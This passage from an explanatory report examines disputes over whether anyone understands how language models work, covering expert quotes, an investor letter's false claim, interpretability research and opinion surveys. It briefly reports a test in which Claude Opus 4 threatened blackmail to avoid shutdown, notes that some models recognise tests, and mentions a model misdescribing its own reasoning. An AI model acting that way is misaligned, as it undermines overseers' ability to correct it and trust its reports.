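| Sutskever, in Fortune | March 2021 | "we don't understand how these neural networks work" | Mechanism | Yes, for nearly all behaviour |
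| Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in If Anyone Builds It | November 2023 | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" | Mechanism | No |
| Casado | December 2023 | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" | Mechanism | No |
| Altman, in Axios | May 2024 | "We certainly have not solved interpretability" | Mechanism | Yes |
| Gao, quoted in If Anyone Builds It | 2024 | "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work" | Mechanism | Yes, apart from some very small networks |
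| Amodei | April 2025 | "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" | Mechanism | Mostly; researchers had traced a few behaviours |
| Wattenberg, in Quanta Magazine | April 2025 | "We're well ahead of where we were five years ago" | Mechanism | Yes |
| Bau Lab | 2025 | "AI systems are black boxes" | Mechanism | Partly; researchers can see inside but struggle to follow |
| Salvaggio, of Cybernetic Forests | June 2025 | "We know how LLMs work" | Architecture and objective | Yes |
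| OpenAI | November 2025 | "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge" | Objective and mechanism | Mostly; post-training does target some behaviours |
| Guest and colleagues | May 2026 | "We do know the mechanistic structure of such models" | Architecture | Yes |
| SignalFire | June 2026 | "a complete understanding of the fundamental building blocks" | Architecture | Yes for what the parts do, less so for why they work well |
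| Mallen, in Axios | September 2026 | "you're sort of growing it" | Mechanism | Yes, as a comparison |
| Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" | Prediction | Plausibly; some models recognise tests |
| Altman, in Axios | September 2026 | "no one fully understands the consequences of this" | None of the four | Yes, but it concerns AI's effects on the world |

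None of these people says that the architecture is unknown, and only Andreessen Horowitz and Casado say that researchers have solved the mechanism. The rest agree much more than their words suggest. Salvaggio says that we know how language models work, but he writes in the same article that it remains opaque how a model infers particular correlations from its training data. He also says that Amodei, whose words he criticises elsewhere, "is speaking accurately" about the connections between neurons. Wattenberg, who compared a language model to a tomato plant that nobody can explain, said in the same interview that he was optimistic about progress.

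Altman's remark of September 2026, made in a preview of GPT-6 Astra two days before the model's release, was about the consequences of very capable AI. Axios quotes it in a column about companies that don't understand their own models, so it is easy to misread. The remark would be just as true if researchers could fully explain how a model works. The engineers who built the first cars knew what every part of the engine did but could not have foreseen suburbs or traffic jams.

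According to SignalFire, the people who say we understand language models tend to be the models' harshest critics, and it gives Yann LeCun and the linguist Emily Bender as examples. The evidence for this is thin. LeCun's view that models regurgitate their training data and Bender and others' description of them as "stochastic parrots" are claims about what the models can do. Someone could hold either view without claiming to know how a model reaches a particular answer.

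### How "resolved" reached two governments

In early November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter about its concerns. The firm said that people who want safety guidelines often object that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions, but that recent advancements, which it didn't name, had "resolved this issue".

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the signatories included LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta; the programmer John Carmack; the economist Tyler Cowen; and about a dozen others. Press Herald also names the heads of three technology companies: Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had called AI regulation "a terrible idea".

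The firm made the same claim to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into language models. Casado repeated it on 6 December 2023 in written testimony to a US Senate forum, with "solved" in place of "resolved". His statement and *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* also both contain a passage on national security that begins "It's not hyperbole to assert", though his goes on to discuss the American economy rather than the British. The sentence about black boxes was probably stock text too, which would help explain how it reached three official audiences.

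Casado uses the sentence in his statement to argue for open source. He writes that openly published code is safe because thousands or even millions of people check every line for flaws, and that this "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". The argument works for ordinary software because programmers can read the lines, but nobody can find a flaw in a language model by reading its weights. The argument therefore applies to AI only if somebody has solved the black box problem. A weaker version holds even if nobody has, because outsiders can at least test an open model and experiment on its insides, as the researchers who traced circuits in Llama did.

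Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false" and called it "massively against the scientific consensus", Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*. The state of the research supports him. Only about a month before the letter, Anthropic had announced that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in a small one-layer transformer. Three years later, researchers can still trace only some of a commercial model's answers, and those incompletely.

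*Links For February 2024* (2024), a monthly list of curiosities on the blog Astral Codex Ten, included the testimony to the Lords. When people pressed Carmack about the letter, he said he "hadn't proofread" it. The statement was "clearly incorrect", he said, "but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also acknowledged that the claim was untrue, but according to Lovely, he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline several months later. Neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

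Carmack's explanation is a reason not to read much into the other signatures. LeCun, for example, had acknowledged in his 2017 reply to Rahimi that theory lagged behind practice, and he may well have signed because he agreed with the letter's case against regulation.

Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, argued that Anthropic oversold its interpretability results and that this seemed to have led to the investors' mistaken claim. Casper had listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders might do, and judged that it did three of them. The other seven included finding and removing a harmful behaviour better than rival methods could. Commenters replied that Anthropic had always said much remained to be done, and that the investors were responsible for their own error. Casper accepted these points as "basically fair" but still thought that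 researchers should write defensively, so that others can't easily misuse their words. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of what the investors had read before writing their letter.

### Deep Blue, biology and the brain

People can agree that they mean the mechanism, and agree on every experiment, but still disagree about whether anyone understands it, because they differ on how much knowledge understanding requires.

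Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as their standard for understanding an AI. They write that its engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, and that it meant nothing else. The engineers could also have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of this, though they say they didn't calculate the figure. They also estimate that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the big problems in AI require.

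Deep Blue's engineers could not work out its moves in their heads, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. The Deep Blue standard therefore requires knowing what a system's parts mean and do, but not being able to predict its behaviour. Cammarata's audits of single neurons, which are more recent than the figure of a thousandth, are a step towards that standard. But "responds mainly to the Titanic" describes a neuron far less exactly than an engineer could describe a number that stores the value of a rook.

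Nanda, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that his field sometimes feels like trying to invent "the biology of neural networks". Biologists have never had a complete account of a cell, but nobody concludes that they understand nothing about cells. By this standard, tracing one behaviour in one model adds to our understanding even if we don't understand the rest of the model.

The comparison with biology can also support pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to conclude that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than AI researchers know about their models. This would be striking if true, because AI researchers can record every neuron in a model, which neuroscientists can't do in a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute part of the difference to the age and funding of the two fields. But they offer no way to measure it, and it's hard to see how anyone could put knowledge of a brain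 and knowledge of a language model on one scale.

One demonstration shows how much the choice of standard matters. Language models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In late 2024, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked Llama-3.1-8B which number was bigger and looked at its strongest activations, especially at the word "bigger". They had already collected the texts that triggered each activation and trained another model to summarise those texts in English. Some of the strongest activations related to the attacks of 11 September, dates in general, or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 when read as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer.

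Yudkowsky applauded as soon as the demonstration ended. He had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly, but he also reflected that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. A biologist who found the cause of a symptom and relieved it by blocking that cause would probably say they understood the symptom, while an engineer would want to know what all the other activations were doing.

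Altman suggested a third standard in Geneva. Nobody understands a person's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level", he said, and yet people can follow rules and explain why they think something. By this standard, an AI company would only need its model to behave reliably and explain its answers well. But a model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right, as when Claude described how it had added two numbers. Salvaggio agrees with Altman "in one sense" but objects that people outside the companies don't know which rules the models are following. Companies could publish more about their training data and the instructions they give their models without any advance in interpretability.

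Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". LeCun's example of the steam engine doesn't refute this, because James Watt knew what each valve and piston was for, even though he lacked a general theory of heat. He met something like the Deep Blue standard. The builders of language models lack a general theory and also don't know what most of the learned parts do. Amodei's own comparison, with growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, is closer. People have done that for thousands of years, so whether this lack of understanding is unprecedented depends on whether farming and brewing count as technology.

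### What each side stands to gain

People on each side of the dispute suspect that the other side has a stake in what it says. Jack Clark, who is in charge of policy at Anthropic, told Vox in 2023, "I think the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

Some critics argue that mystery helps sell AI. Guest and colleagues write that people have co-opted the word "understanding" to sell AI "through mystification". Salvaggio's commercial reasoning is that a product its makers can't control is shoddy, unless they can make the lack of control inspire awe. His main example is a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The testers had set up a fictional scenario that left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting the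 shutdown, and it threatened blackmail in 84% of its responses. News reports treated this as a glimpse into a mysterious mind.

These examples show that mystery makes good publicity, but there is some evidence that it also drives customers away. Amodei writes that businesses avoid language models in many high-stakes settings because nobody can set firm limits on their errors, and that the law can rule them out for mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain. He plans to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage for Anthropic. The company therefore would gain from making models less mysterious, even though it also gains something from saying that they are mysterious.

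A second suspicion concerns research money, because people who say that nobody understands AI often go on to ask for funds or staff to study it. Bau Lab's submission follows its remark about black boxes with the argument that many ambitious applications can't be built until this changes, under the heading "Interpretability is the Key to AI Leadership". Amodei's essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. Yudkowsky and Soares once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on such research, though they thought other groups were better placed to use the money than their own.

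The foundation did not spend the billion. The two writers guess that in early 2025 interpretability received about 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. If people said that nobody understands AI in order to raise money, the claim had not worked well. Casper's complaint about Anthropic also points to the opposite incentive, because a research team that wants continued support has to show progress as well as an unsolved problem.

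The written evidence is strongest for the third accusation, that some people deny the problem to avoid regulation. Casado made the claim while arguing against regulation, and the letter to Biden came days after the executive order. Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake, with investments in OpenAI among others, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) later opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models, arguing that it would "hinder innovation and investment".

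Opponents of regulation can also use experts' ignorance as an argument. Lovely reports that Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, called SB 1047 premature because the science of AI safety "is still in its infancy". Amodei makes a milder version of this argument when he says that governments shouldn't yet require companies to scan their models with interpretability tools, because the methods are too undeveloped for anyone to know what to ask for.

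Companies that warn about their own products face a matching charge. Smaller firms and their investors told Press Herald in 2023 that the market leaders welcomed regulation because it would keep competitors out. This may be true of some rules, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's bill SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for large changes to it.

None of these motives shows that anyone's claim is false. Andreessen Horowitz's claim would have been just as wrong if a charity with no investments had made it. Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability, but his sentence about it is still mostly right. Motives are a good reason to check claims, and to give extra weight to claims that don't help the people making them. Salvaggio gains nothing by conceding that the inner workings are opaque, and Casado gained nothing by admitting that the problem remained unsolved.

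### Which causes explain the most

One way to rank the causes of disagreement is to ask what would change the verdict on each of the fifteen statements in the table. The ranking is only a rough guide, because journalists and campaigners tend to quote the most striking sentences.

Experts contradict each other most often because they are talking about different things. The statements by Sutskever, Gao, Amodei and the Bau Lab would be false if they were about the architecture, and those by Salvaggio and by Guest and colleagues would be false if they were about what a model has learned. The wording of these six statements doesn't make clear which of the four senses the speaker had in mind. Altman's remark is a seventh case, because it is about consequences and seems to belong to the dispute only if readers mistake its subject.

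Second, whether five of the statements are true depends on the standard for understanding. Sutskever, Gao, Amodei and Bau Lab are right if understanding requires anything like what Deep Blue's engineers knew about it, but they exaggerate if partial knowledge counts. SignalFire's claim of "complete understanding" of the building blocks is true if that means knowing what attention computes, but not if it means knowing why attention works so well.

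The third explanation is plain error, which accounts for the two statements from Andreessen Horowitz and its partner. The remaining five statements, by Altman in 2024, Wattenberg, OpenAI, Mallen and Hubinger, conflict with nothing in the table except perhaps those two. Motives come last because knowing them would not change any of the verdicts, though they may explain why a claim that Carmack found "clearly incorrect" was presented to a president, a Senate forum and the House of Lords.

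## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most of the fifteen statements come from people who run companies, write for the public or talk to reporters. Surveys reach thousands of researchers who do none of these things. Several surveys include related questions, such as whether a model can explain itself or what worries researchers most, but these don't directly measure whether researchers think we understand language models.

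### Will users know a model's "true reasons" in 2028?

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of the people it contacted responded, 2,778 in all. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

To keep the survey short, most questions went to only some of the respondents. 912 people were asked whether, for typical leading AI systems in 2028, it "will be possible for users to know the true reasons" for a particular choice. This meant that the AI correctly explains, in a way people can follow, how it arrived at the choice.

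| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | Around 50% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

Twenty percent of respondents gave better than even odds, and 61% gave worse. Using the midpoint of each answer's range, the average probability was about 36%.

This question comes closer than any other in these surveys to how the models work, but it concerns the model's account of itself, not what researchers can find out. For example, Claude did not give its true reasons when it said that it had carried the 1, but researchers could still trace much of how it had added the numbers. The question also calls for a forecast, so someone who thought in 2023 that nobody understood these systems could consistently have answered "likely" if they expected rapid progress.

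The same survey asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and between 649 and 667 people answered for each one. The median answer was "even chance" for whether such systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, compared with "unlikely" for 2028. Respondents may have expected explanations to improve over those fifteen years. But the 2028 question asked about *typical* systems, and it's more likely that *some* systems will have a trait than that typical ones will, so the different wording could account for part of the change.

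Of the respondents who rated how likely AI systems were to have certain traits in 2043, 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans. This result is about how well people can predict the systems, which is only loosely related to how well they understand them. For example, a system could surprise people by being unusually good at something, which would be weak evidence of whether its makers understood it.

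Small changes of wording made a large difference elsewhere in the survey. In Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the preprint of the same study, respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. Wording could easily have a similar effect on answers to a question containing the word "understand".

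### Who misunderstands what?

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents to what extent worries about AI's future risks come from a misunderstanding of the research. In 2023, 11% chose "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Another 29% said somewhat, 15% not much and 2% hardly at all. The first two answers together made up 55%, down from 59% a year earlier.

This doesn't necessarily support the people who say that language models are no mystery, because a researcher can believe both that the public misunderstands AI research and that researchers don't know what happens inside their models. The question is also unclear about which concerns it covers, so one respondent may have been thinking of killer robots in films and another of warnings from colleagues.

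In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues contacted 6,323 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and 327 (about 5%) took part. They asked, among other questions, whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The respondents split almost evenly. Their answers concern what a model could understand, so they are not evidence about how well people understand models.

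### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 AI researchers in more than 90 countries to take a survey. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started it, and the team analysed responses from 4,260 (4.3%). More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

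One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The researchers gave each answer up to three labels.

| Label | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | 201 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 190 |
| Black box | 3.8% | 141 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Expert understanding | 1.6% | 59 |

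One of the answers labelled "black box" directly concerns this dispute: "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." The example for "expert understanding" is less relevant, because it concerns the inability of researchers and others to understand AI's limits, risks and effects on society. Like Altman's remark about consequences, it could be true even if we completely understood the mechanism. The 1.6% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers worry that nobody knows how models work.

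The 3.8% is the share of respondents to the UCL survey whose main worry was that models are black boxes. The other respondents could also believe that the mechanism is unknown, but worry more about something else. Similarly, an anaesthetist might say that tired staff are the biggest danger in an operating theatre, and also that science can't fully explain how general anaesthetics work.

The labels also involved judgement. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the labelling, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team tried automated methods and then chose to label by hand. One person worried about using AI for important decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". The team labelled this "alignment and control", although much of the complaint is about not knowing whether the AI is aligned.

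Karanam was struck by how many researchers worried about what people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam contrasts these with worries about AI itself, such as its opacity. The finding suggests that headlines about mysterious machines give a poor idea of what concerns most researchers, whatever they believe about the machines.

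### Who didn't answer

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not respond, which skews the results if their views differ from those of the people who did. For example, if the researchers who worry most about black boxes were twice as likely as others to write an answer, their true share would be about 1.9% instead of 3.8%.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take part in the AI Impacts survey but didn't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell suggests that such surveys attract junior people who get less e-mail and people keen to make their views known. Mitchell also objects that AI Impacts didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could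 compare, but nobody can check whether the people who didn't respond hold different opinions.

Both surveys are also old for this field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the UCL team collected its answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The answers also came before researchers traced how Claude adds, found emergent misalignment, and returned to studying single neurons. Any of these developments could have changed a respondent's mind, in either direction.

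### Do researchers want explanations less than the public does?

The UCL team also asked researchers to choose between four statements about explaining AI decisions. The same choice had appeared in a survey of 4,010 British adults in November and December 2022, Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The British respondents answered as follows:

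| Opinion | British public |
|---|---|
| The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| AI should sometimes give an explanation, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| AI should always give an explanation, even if that makes all decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The remaining tenth or so didn't know or preferred not to say. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers were, on average, less concerned than the British public about the need for explanation. The first report on their survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists this among its main findings.

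The British result may overstate support for explanations. Although 79% chose one of the last three statements, the most popular statement combines two opinions. Someone may choose it because they want a human to decide about their welfare benefits, whether or not an AI could explain itself. Only 22% said that an AI should always explain its decisions, even if that makes it less accurate.

The comparison has other problems. The researchers came from all over the world, and the public sample only from Britain. The British survey was also under way when ChatGPT came out, but the timing probably doesn't explain the difference, since the British public again put explanations ahead of accuracy in a second round in 2024 and 2025, according to NatCen, a social research organisation. O'Donovan and colleagues add that researchers are likely to have a more technical idea of what the question means.

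Even if the difference is real, there are at least three possible reasons for it. Researchers might value accuracy more. They might think they already know how the systems work. Or they might want explanations as much as anyone but doubt that the available ones are true. The second reason would support Guest and colleagues, and the third would support their opponents. The survey question can't distinguish these reasons because it is about what people want from AI, not what they believe about it.

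Before answering, respondents to the British survey also read that some AI decisions may be impossible to explain, which is itself disputed. This was a reasonable way to set up a choice between explanation and accuracy, but it means the answers are not evidence about whether such explanations exist.

### Thirty-four people who use explanation methods

A survey of people who work with explanations gives some support to the third possible reason. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Its main analysis leaves out nine who didn't need a separate method to explain their models, because they had used only models simple enough to read directly.

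Of the other 34, 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight either hadn't tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. People can find an explanation useful without knowing whether it is true. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

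The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. Fifteen out of 34 people is 44%, but even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 27% to 61%. This sample wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

The survey also covers explanation methods in general. Twenty-four of the 34 had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Only four had used mechanistic interpretability, too few to represent the researchers who look for circuits and features inside language models.

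In the same paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explaining or interpreting AI, all from three leading conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation is. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 test cases. They suggest that even specialists seldom say what standard an explanation has to meet, which is also one of the main causes of the public disagreement.

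### The certainty trough

When the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, he found that the people one step away from the technical work were the most certain about the missiles' accuracy. They used the official accuracy figures to run the missile programme and had few doubts about them. The engineers who built and tested the systems were less certain, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the figures. People further away, such as supporters of rival weapons, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips at the middle group.

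The black box letter of 2023 fits this pattern well, since the investors behind it were one step removed from the research and far more confident than the researchers. But one example can't establish a pattern, and counterexamples are easy to find. Guest and colleagues criticize the AI industry and show little doubt that people understand neural networks.

O'Donovan and colleagues report more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. They conclude from this that their survey supports a related idea, "distance lends enchantment", which means that people become more confident as they get further from the work. This is simpler than MacKenzie's claim that confidence rises with distance and then falls.

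The UCL data are not a good test of either claim, for three reasons. First, O'Donovan and colleagues mostly measured how opinions were spread across the group, which is not the same as how uncertain people were. If half of a group is sure that models are understood and the other half is sure that they aren't, nobody in it is uncertain, even though the group is divided. A group can also agree that the chances are even, in which case everyone is uncertain.

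The survey also compares researchers only with the public, but MacKenzie's idea is mainly about people in between, such as managers, investors and engineers who build products with models that other companies trained. Some of the UCL respondents do theoretical work and others apply existing AI systems, so a few of the researchers may themselves belong in the trough.

One result points away from enchantment. On a question about the data that companies should be allowed to use for training, 25% of the British public said "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. This could reflect the return of doubt on the far side of MacKenzie's trough, but it could equally mean that many people had never thought about training data.

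The AI Impacts survey measures individual uncertainty better because respondents gave probabilities. 64% of them gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad long-term outcome from advanced AI. But all the respondents were researchers, so the survey has no other group to compare them with.

### Four questions that would measure the disagreement

None of these surveys asked researchers how well they, or anyone else, understand language models. The closest questions were about AI's explanations of itself, the public's misunderstandings, and what people worry about or want. A survey could measure the disagreement directly by asking one question about each of the four things a researcher might claim to understand. All four questions should name the same openly published model, such as Olmo 3, so that respondents have the same system in mind.

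| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | If you had this model's code and weights, could you state every operation it performs on a given prompt? | Yes, partly or no |
| Training objective | If you knew all the examples, formulas and rewards in its training, how much of the reason it can add two numbers would you know? | All, most, a little or none |
| Mechanism | For how many of 100 random everyday prompts could researchers today describe the main steps to the answer, well enough to predict what changing a step would do? | A number from 0 to 100, with a range |
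| Prediction | Suppose that training on 6,000 new examples greatly changed its answers to unrelated questions. If you had read the examples first, what is the chance that you would have foreseen the change? | A probability |

Almost everyone should answer yes to the architecture question, including people who say in public that nobody understands these models. If they don't, the disagreement is deeper than it seems. The mechanism question will probably produce the widest range of answers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a useful reference point, though they didn't choose the prompts at random.

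A survey should follow each answer by asking, "Would you call that understanding the model?" If two researchers both say that their field could explain 25 prompts out of 100, but only one calls this understanding, they disagree about what the word means or how much knowledge is enough. If one says 5 and the other says 80, they disagree about the state of the research, and someone could check who is closer by trying to explain 100 prompts.

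Surveys should also ask respondents to guess how their colleagues will answer. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question: how much people disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at everything. Only 10% said "a lot". If both camps gave similar answers about language models but expected the other camp's answers to be very different, much of the disagreement would come from misreading each other.

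To test MacKenzie's idea, the survey would need to include people who train models, study their internals, or build products with them, as well as investors and critics outside the field. The ranges each group gave for the mechanism question would show how certain its members are. The prediction question could ask respondents to forecast the effects of real sets of training examples when the organisers already know the results. The organisers could then measure how well respondents predict a model, instead of relying only on respondents' own estimates of their ability.

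## What the disagreement does to public trust

Most people hear about the dispute through the news, usually as the claim that nobody knows how AI works. That claim could put people off chatbots, make chatbots seem more impressive, or lead people to check the answers more carefully. The effect probably depends on which kind of understanding readers think is missing.

### What the public hears

In June 2025, Axios wrote of large language models that "the companies building them don't know exactly why or how they work". The columnists support this with several kinds of claims. They write that experts can't explain why a model chooses particular words, which concerns the mechanism, and they mention an earlier Axios story about developers who can't always predict what their systems will do. They add that neither the companies nor Congress understands how powerful AI will be in a year, which concerns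 the technology's future. They also say that engineers know what data their models draw on, but readers who stop at the opening sentence won't learn that.

MIT Technology Review (2024) wrote that "nobody knows exactly how—or why" deep learning works, in an article mainly about grokking and other surprises in training. The missing knowledge was a theory of why training succeeds, but few readers would guess that from the sentence alone. Quanta Magazine (2025) wrote more broadly that for people who build language models, understanding is "about the one thing they haven't achieved".

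The broadest wording is in the headline of a 2026 New York Times magazine article, *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*. In a passage quoted on Wladawsky-Berger's technology blog, Oliver Whang contrasts neural networks with the chess computer Deep Blue and concludes that AI "can baffle its own creators". Some of his examples are medical models that work on biological data and produce no words. Readers could easily assume that a warning about cancer diagnosis also applies to the ChatGPT they use to plan holidays.

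None of these articles reports what readers took the words to mean. Readers who don't know that understanding a model can mean several things will probably compare it to ordinary products. If a carmaker admitted that it didn't know how its cars worked, buyers would assume that it couldn't repair them or promise that the brakes would hold. Axios encourages this reading by contrasting language models with Microsoft Word, which does "precisely what it's engineered to do". Readers are therefore likely to conclude that developers can't predict or control their models, although most of the evidence in such articles is about how the models work internally.

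Readers may also confuse what companies keep secret with what nobody understands. In Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio recalls that when campaigners first complained about black boxes, they meant things like the data a bank used to automate loan decisions. The bank could have disclosed that data, just as AI companies could publish their training data and the hidden instructions they give a chatbot. Readers who hear that even a model's makers don't understand it may not think to ask for the information the makers do have.

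### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?*

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
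| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had no "don't know" option. Random guessing among four answers would give each 25%, and the survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, so the 28% who chose word prediction is barely distinguishable from chance. People who regularly use AI did no better, at 27%. On a separate question about how AI learned to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down the rules.

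These answers suggest that most people don't think of chatbots as mysterious. In the three wrong answers, somebody has written the reply or stored it in advance, so an engineer could trace any reply to its source. People who believe this may find the headlines baffling, or may never have absorbed them. Their belief in a database is somewhat reasonable, since many chatbots can now search the web. Even the answer that Mishra counts as correct describes the training objective, not the mechanism.

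Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up facts will trust it too much. That is plausible, because a database doesn't usually invent records. In the same survey, only 51% knew that "hallucination" means an AI makes things up, while 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind. But Mishra's figures don't show whether people who think chatbots look up facts trust them more than other people do.

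In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI every day, could say what "LLM" stands for. Someone can use a chatbot sensibly without knowing the abbreviation, just as most drivers manage without knowing what "ABS" stands for.

### Worry and use are both widespread

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half now use chatbots and about a quarter do so every day. Yet according to Good Morning America, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. About two thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. Roughly six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

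Fear of the unfamiliar doesn't easily explain these figures. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although younger people use chatbots more. When Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why not, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. The five reasons Pew offered didn't include the makers' lack of understanding of chatbots, so the survey can't show how many people avoid them for that reason.

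Polls suggest that people can use chatbots without much faith in them. In 2024, the polling organisation AP-NORC found that only 8% of Americans thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts (Fortune, 2024). By early 2026, about four in ten told Pew that they used chatbots to search for information. Some of them may have changed their minds, but others probably think chatbots are worth asking even though their answers need checking. Many people are using chatbots, whether or not the Axios column is right to predict that "no one will trust a machine that makes stuff up".

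AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024, Pew found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (The Next Web, 2026). O'Donovan and colleagues call it a flawed habit to blame mistrust on ignorance, though some of the researchers they surveyed worry that the public misunderstands AI. Their respondents and the British public differed much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Both groups chose the same three main harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Fully understanding how a model works wouldn't remove any of these harms, since criminals and advertisers could still use it.

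### Does a sense of magic make people keener?

American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) compares a chatbot to a genie that grants wishes without explaining how. If people see chatbots that way, hearing that even the makers can't explain them might add to their appeal. The closest evidence is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025).

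In most of their seven studies, the researchers found that people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. Most people expect the opposite, as did all 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company. In the first study, they compared 27 countries. When one country's score for AI skills was double another's, agreement with favourable statements about AI products and companies tended to be about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 points lower after allowing for differences in income, education and life expectancy. In the other six, individuals took a test of 17 or 25 questions about AI.

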